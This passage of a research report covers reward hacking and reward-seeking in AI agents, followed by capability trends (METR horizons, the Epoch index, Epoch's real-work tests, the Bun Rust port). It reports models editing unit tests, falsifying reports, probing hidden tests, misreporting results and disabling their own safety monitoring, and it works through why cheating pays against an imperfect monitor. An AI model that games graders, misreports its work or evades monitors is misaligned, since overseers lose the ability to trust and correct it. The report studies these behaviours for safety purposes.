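| Late in the run | 9% | 87% | 78 |

The late version broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it much less honest. It already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted, and it mostly stopped doing so when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report.

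### How far the o3 result extends

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but smaller and mixed on Agentic Coding, the test most like an ordinary coding agent's work. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the model may have recalled the documents less often there. Their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run. The versions they tested were also intermediate ones, without the safety training developers normally add before release.

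*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but the null result could also come from the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times before they worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

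Højmark and colleagues also report a more controlled comparison, using two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests the models could edit. Both models had learned to pass by changing the tests. The researchers measured how far each model's choice between comprehensions and loops followed the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the reward-hacking one. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. This is better evidence for a general disposition than a rising benchmark score would be, because the choice measured was unrelated to the original cheating.

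Other developers' models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that weren't, and that the distinction grew during training. Interfering with the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some of this never appears in the model's written reasoning, so a developer who reads only that reasoning could miss it.

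### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward-hack in its production training environments also misbehaved in other settings. One possible explanation is that a model trained to cheat learns that it may ignore its developers' intentions, including on tasks with no tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute ran a follow-up study, and their results look weaker. Misbehaviour was rare on all their evaluations but one, and the margins of error were fairly wide. Reward hacking can probably lead to broader misbehaviour, but how often may depend on the model and the details of training.

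Incidents involving finished agents are harder to trace to rewards. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September 2026, after acknowledging that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The following month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

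Over-persistence would fit training that rewards finishing the task and gives too little weight to how the agent does it. But the model might also have learned to avoid monitoring, or it might have misread its instructions. Telling these explanations apart would require experiments on the model, such as changing its beliefs about monitoring, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3's beliefs about its grader.

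### How an unrewarded habit spreads

A reward does not have to mention a habit to strengthen it. The habit only has to be more common in successful attempts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here *s* is how strongly one output shows a trait, *T* is the average of *s* over all the model's outputs, and ω is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely.

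Suppose that 20% of an agent's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and that these attempts pass more often. An update makes them 1.5 times as likely on average, so they make up 30% of attempts. The equation gives the same increase, 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1. The increase is the same whether the reasoning helped the attempts pass or merely accompanied something else that did.

The equation follows from the definitions, so a developer must still measure which traits go with success to predict which will spread. It does imply that a trait absent from every output cannot spread this way. Similarly, in the evidence on new abilities, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened behaviour the model already produced at least occasionally.

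Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

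No one rewarded agreement itself, but a model that is poor at arithmetic can raise its score by following a suggestion that is right half the time, because a random guess among four answers is right only a quarter of the time. A stronger model would gain less from following suggestions on easy sums. But on a hard software task, even a strong model may find it easier to work out what the grader checks than to solve the problem.

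### Why variety could help and harm

Training in many different environments is the usual way to make useful skills general, and practice in 18 harnesses helped Bai and colleagues' models in Claude Code. However, this variety may also encourage reward-seeking, although a developer might expect it to remove such shortcuts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes the same link, using a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough.

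If a model has 12,000 training attempts spread over 12 environments, for example, it gets 1,000 attempts to learn the best approach to each. With 1,200 environments, it gets only 10 attempts at each, too few to learn much specific to any of them. In both cases, all 12,000 attempts can give it practice in strategies that work everywhere. These include working out what the grader checks, but also reading the instructions carefully and testing its own work. On this argument, we should expect varied training to favour general strategies, but we cannot predict which ones.

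Whether training favours reward-seeking over helpfulness may depend on the accuracy of the graders. A reward-seeking model earns more than a helpful one if some graders are faulty, and audits of public coding tasks have found many faulty graders. Even if every grader is accurate, the two models can earn the same rewards, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training then has no way to penalise the reward-seeking.

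Tests that are too strict may create a similar incentive. If a test rejects a reasonable fix, the model can earn the reward only by guessing what the test expects. Varied environments with many different faults could then be the worst combination, because no single trick works in all of them, but the general strategy of looking for a fault does. This is an inference from the theory and the audits, not an experimental result. To test it, a developer could vary the number of environments and the share of faulty graders separately, while keeping compute fixed, and then measure reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues did.

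### Countermeasures in training

Hidden tests are the most direct fix for the postage example. If the grader also checks a 4-kilogram parcel, the special case fails and the model gains nothing from it. But hidden tests work only if they cover enough cases and stay hidden. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to try to learn about a task's hidden tests. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that harness.

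A penalty for regressions, such as Surge AI's rule that breaking any existing test cancels the reward, stops an agent from earning reward by breaking old features. It does little against special cases such as the added line for 3-kilogram parcels, which would pass this check because it breaks nothing that worked before.

Audits remove tasks with faulty graders before training starts. The experiments on audited coding tasks found benchmark gains of a few points at most, but did not measure whether the model became less inclined to cheat. A model might score the same after an audit but write fewer special cases, or score higher while still looking for weaknesses in the grader. Faulty graders are also not the only cause of reward hacking. In Polar's trials, it appeared when the trainer credited every request in a rollout separately.

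A developer can also punish cheating that a monitor detects, but this works only if the monitor catches enough of it. Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 5% of the time and earns 1, for an average reward of 0.05. Cheating earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −0.5 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 60% of cheats, the average reward for cheating is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10, twice that of honest work. If it catches 80%, the average is −0.20. The 60% monitor would be enough on a task where honest work succeeds half the time, so cheating has the largest advantage on the hard tasks that developers need to keep improving a model. Baum (2026) warns in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor.

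Inoculation prompting is based on the assumption that some cheating will get through. The developer tells the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that cheating no longer means defying instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects. In the UK study, a prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. This is only weak evidence that the method backfires, because the rates in the UK study were low and the margins of error wide.

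Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, broadly improved results on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO, or about 51,000 rollouts. The trained model improved in areas left out of training and better resisted prompts to adopt a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data was not good enough for newer models or because those models had less room to improve. Where the method worked, it improved the model's general disposition, so the spread of traits through reinforcement learning is not always harmful.

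Evidence from commercial training is less direct. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that what it calls biased reasoning has decreased over time across its production models. It hypothesises that updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the decrease. The company could not find a single root cause of the incidents, and its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, where the acceptable outcome is to leave the task unsolved.

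## The record of deployed systems and how researchers read it

Most of the controlled training experiments used small open models. For the leading commercial models, outsiders mainly see how scores change between releases and what people use the models to do. That record is a good guide to what current agents can do, but it provides little evidence about why they can do it.

### Tasks that take people longer

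METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times professionals with about five years' experience on most of its tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

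$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

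In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates rose faster. The figures below for the two Claude Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on METR's November 2026 update.

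| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week in 20 months takes about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal reports. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40.

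The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long people would take. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced longer and more open-ended tasks, so the newest figures come from a somewhat different test than the older ones.

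*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

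### Whether the trends bend

If agent training was a fundamental advance, progress might have sped up when developers began using it widely, in 2024 and 2025. METR's trend did get steeper. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated the doubling times in the first three rows below from METR's data. The last row uses Faisal's figure, and the growth rates follow from the doubling times.

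| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Longer history | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| As reported in November 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times |

Progress appears to have sped up gradually rather than suddenly. Greenblatt had thought it possible that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after that date, so the forecast was too early but not badly wrong.

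Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time a person needs, and finds that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's original trend, the best models passed through the easy stretch between about mid-2022 and late 2024. That trend may therefore overstate how much models improved in those years, which would make the speed-up since then larger than the table suggests.

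The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, about twice the earlier rate. The change came when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the expected rise in the roughly two months since Astra's release would have been about two and a half points.

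Five points is a small margin for an index that Epoch keeps re-estimating. Astra's score was 166 when Lee analysed its results, three points below its score in November. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point" in the debate about whether AI is now speeding up its own development.

The ECI began rising faster with OpenAI's o1, before most of the openly documented work on long tasks with tools, so agent training doesn't explain the timing well. But nostalgebraist points out in a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the best score across all companies can mislead. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, but the industry's best score didn't speed up twice, because OpenAI led after the first change and Anthropic after the second.

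nostalgebraist suggests that both changes had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. A popular alternative is that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research. A heavily redacted METR study, also from November 2026, estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

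Model size is a third possible explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that the data fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The series is short and noisy, and all three explanations fit it. Agent training alone is a less obvious fit, because Anthropic was already publishing results for Claude as a coding agent in January 2025, well before its trend changed, though it may have been doing much less of that training then.

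### Real work at Epoch AI

Models look less capable in tests on real work than either trend suggests. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model.

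*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a main finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

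An employee who handed in work at this level would have to redo it, so 65% doesn't mean the models saved two-thirds of the effort. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the ones that mattered most. But Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the average score will understate how much work they have taken over.

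Epoch repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that then led its index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. A record score on the index was therefore not enough for a model to take over the remaining jobs at one small research group. The test used few tasks, all from a single employer, so it doesn't show how the models would do in most offices.

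METR's update found a similar divide. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks matter for automating AI research, since a research agent has to decide which experiments are worth running as well as write the code for them.

### A very large rewrite

Software projects show what agents can do when success is easy to check. In 2021, Jarred Sumner started writing Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) recounts how Claude ported Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days in 2026, supervised by one engineer. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public for much of the work.

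The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran the rewrite. He barred the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and divided the code among four working copies. In each copy, 16 instances of Claude wrote and committed files, so 64 ran at once. Each commit had to pass two adversarial reviews. The agents produced the complete translation in about two days, but none of it compiled. Claude then worked through about 1,600 compiler errors, one package at a time, in about 12 hours.

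These two steps took about two and a half of the 11 days, so preparation, debugging and testing presumably took most of the rest. Willison estimates the cost at about $165,000 using Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per original line. More than 90% of the tokens were cached text that the agents reread. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026. Few users noticed the change, which is a good result for a port, and startup is 10% faster on Linux.

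Sumner chose the goal and organised the work, but one person could not have read all the code closely, because that would have meant reviewing almost 50,000 lines a day. Rather than approving each edit, Sumner supervised the process by deciding how to split the work, what the agents could run and what checks a change had to pass. This kind of supervision depends heavily on good automatic checks.

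A port also suits agents unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and the compiler immediately reports many mistakes. Designing a new product offers neither advantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude, and companies have less reason to publicise rewrites that fail. The port is good evidence that agents can now do this kind of work. But Sumner doesn't report repeating it with an earlier model or a simpler harness, so the account doesn't show which improvement made the port possible.

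### Why the trends can't identify a cause

Several things usually change between one leading model and the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space, a publication with early access to the model, calls Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, and a looped model passes its text through some of its layers more than once. The hardware and the model's internal design had therefore changed too.

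The amount of computing a model uses while it works also varies. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations by OpenAI. Longer runs can't explain that gain, but the two models may have used different amounts of computing per minute. Harnesses also affect scores. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in a more powerful one. METR chooses among several harnesses for each new model, which helps bring out each model's abilities but means the trend partly reflects the choice of harness.

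A trend shows only the combined effect of different improvements. METR's tenfold annual growth could come from four improvements that each multiply the horizon by about 1.8, or from one that multiplies it by ten while the other three do nothing. The effects may not be separable even in principle. Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, so a better pretrained model can make the same agent training more effective, and the extra gain is then due to both.

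Developers rarely disclose how much computing each training stage used, though those figures would help. For xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, reinforcement learning seems to have used almost as much computing as pretraining, and the same may be true of GPT-5, from August 2025. These are rough estimates, and neither separates the computing spent on long tasks with tools from that spent on mathematics or short programs. OpenAI names reinforcement learning among the sources of Astra's improvement, but this does not indicate its share.

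The share also matters for forecasting. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50%, the share grows 50-fold, but after that it can at most double. Any further growth has to come from larger budgets or better methods. If the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, progress should slow once it has caught up. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because developers may still be catching up or may have found another source of progress.

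To separate the causes, a developer could train two versions of one pretrained model, one with long tasks and one without, using the same amount of compute for each. It would then test both in the same harness with the same token limit. Only a few companies could run this experiment on a leading model, and they have more reason to spend the compute on improving the next model.

### A new stage of training, or one domain at a time

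Some researchers think developers have found a new way to scale up models. Karpathy's description of verifiable rewards as a major new stage of training suggests this view. If it is right, more computing and more environments should bring further gains, much as more text did for pretraining. nostalgebraist's analysis fits this view because each company's scores, once they began rising faster, kept rising at the faster rate. A single new trick would more likely have produced one jump, followed by a return to the old rate.

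Others think that developers are adding skills in one domain after another. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR measures exactly what the companies train for. When the essay appeared, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models, and these were mostly cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning jobs. A developer could buy similar tasks from Scale, Mercor or Surge and train on them. Solving one or two more of the 14 would lengthen the model's horizon considerably without making it much better at anything else.

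METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, and the trend has continued, so those 14 can't explain all of it. The broader point still holds, because the companies also train on software, security and machine learning in general. This view predicts the gap between checkable work and judgement in both METR's and Epoch's tests, as well as the differences between subjects. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale and 164 on its software engineering scale. If six points mean the same on these scales as on the main index, the difference is about five months of progress at the recent rate.

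Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI take a position between these two. They note that developers sometimes train for particular benchmarks, and that benchmarks favour tasks with easily graded answers, so scores overstate what models can do at work. But they expect economic effects to grow as models do more tasks well enough that nobody has to correct the result, as they already do with chart-making at Epoch. On this account, a model can improve steadily for years but remain of limited use in a job until it stops making its last few common mistakes.

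Naam (2026) is more sceptical about the trends themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

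Part of that gap exists because METR uses self-contained tasks and takes its human times from people new to the project. An experienced employee with months of background knowledge finishes the same kind of job sooner, which makes the agent's horizon look shorter. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The slower growth inside OpenAI is harder to explain this way, although four months is a short period.

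A model that Surge AI trained on office work also got somewhat better at repairing software, which counts against a strict version of the domain-by-domain view. The gain was about a third of the gain on office work, so training in the target domain still mattered more. Surge AI and Mercor would profit under either view, because developers need many varied environments to scale up learning if it is general and need to buy tasks for every profession if it is not.

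METR has looked for the same trend in other domains and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Similar growth rates in many fields suggest a shared cause, which could be better pretraining, general lessons from reinforcement learning, or a developer's decision to train on all those fields at once. Measuring the trend in a field that no developer had trained on would be most informative, but outsiders cannot reliably identify one.
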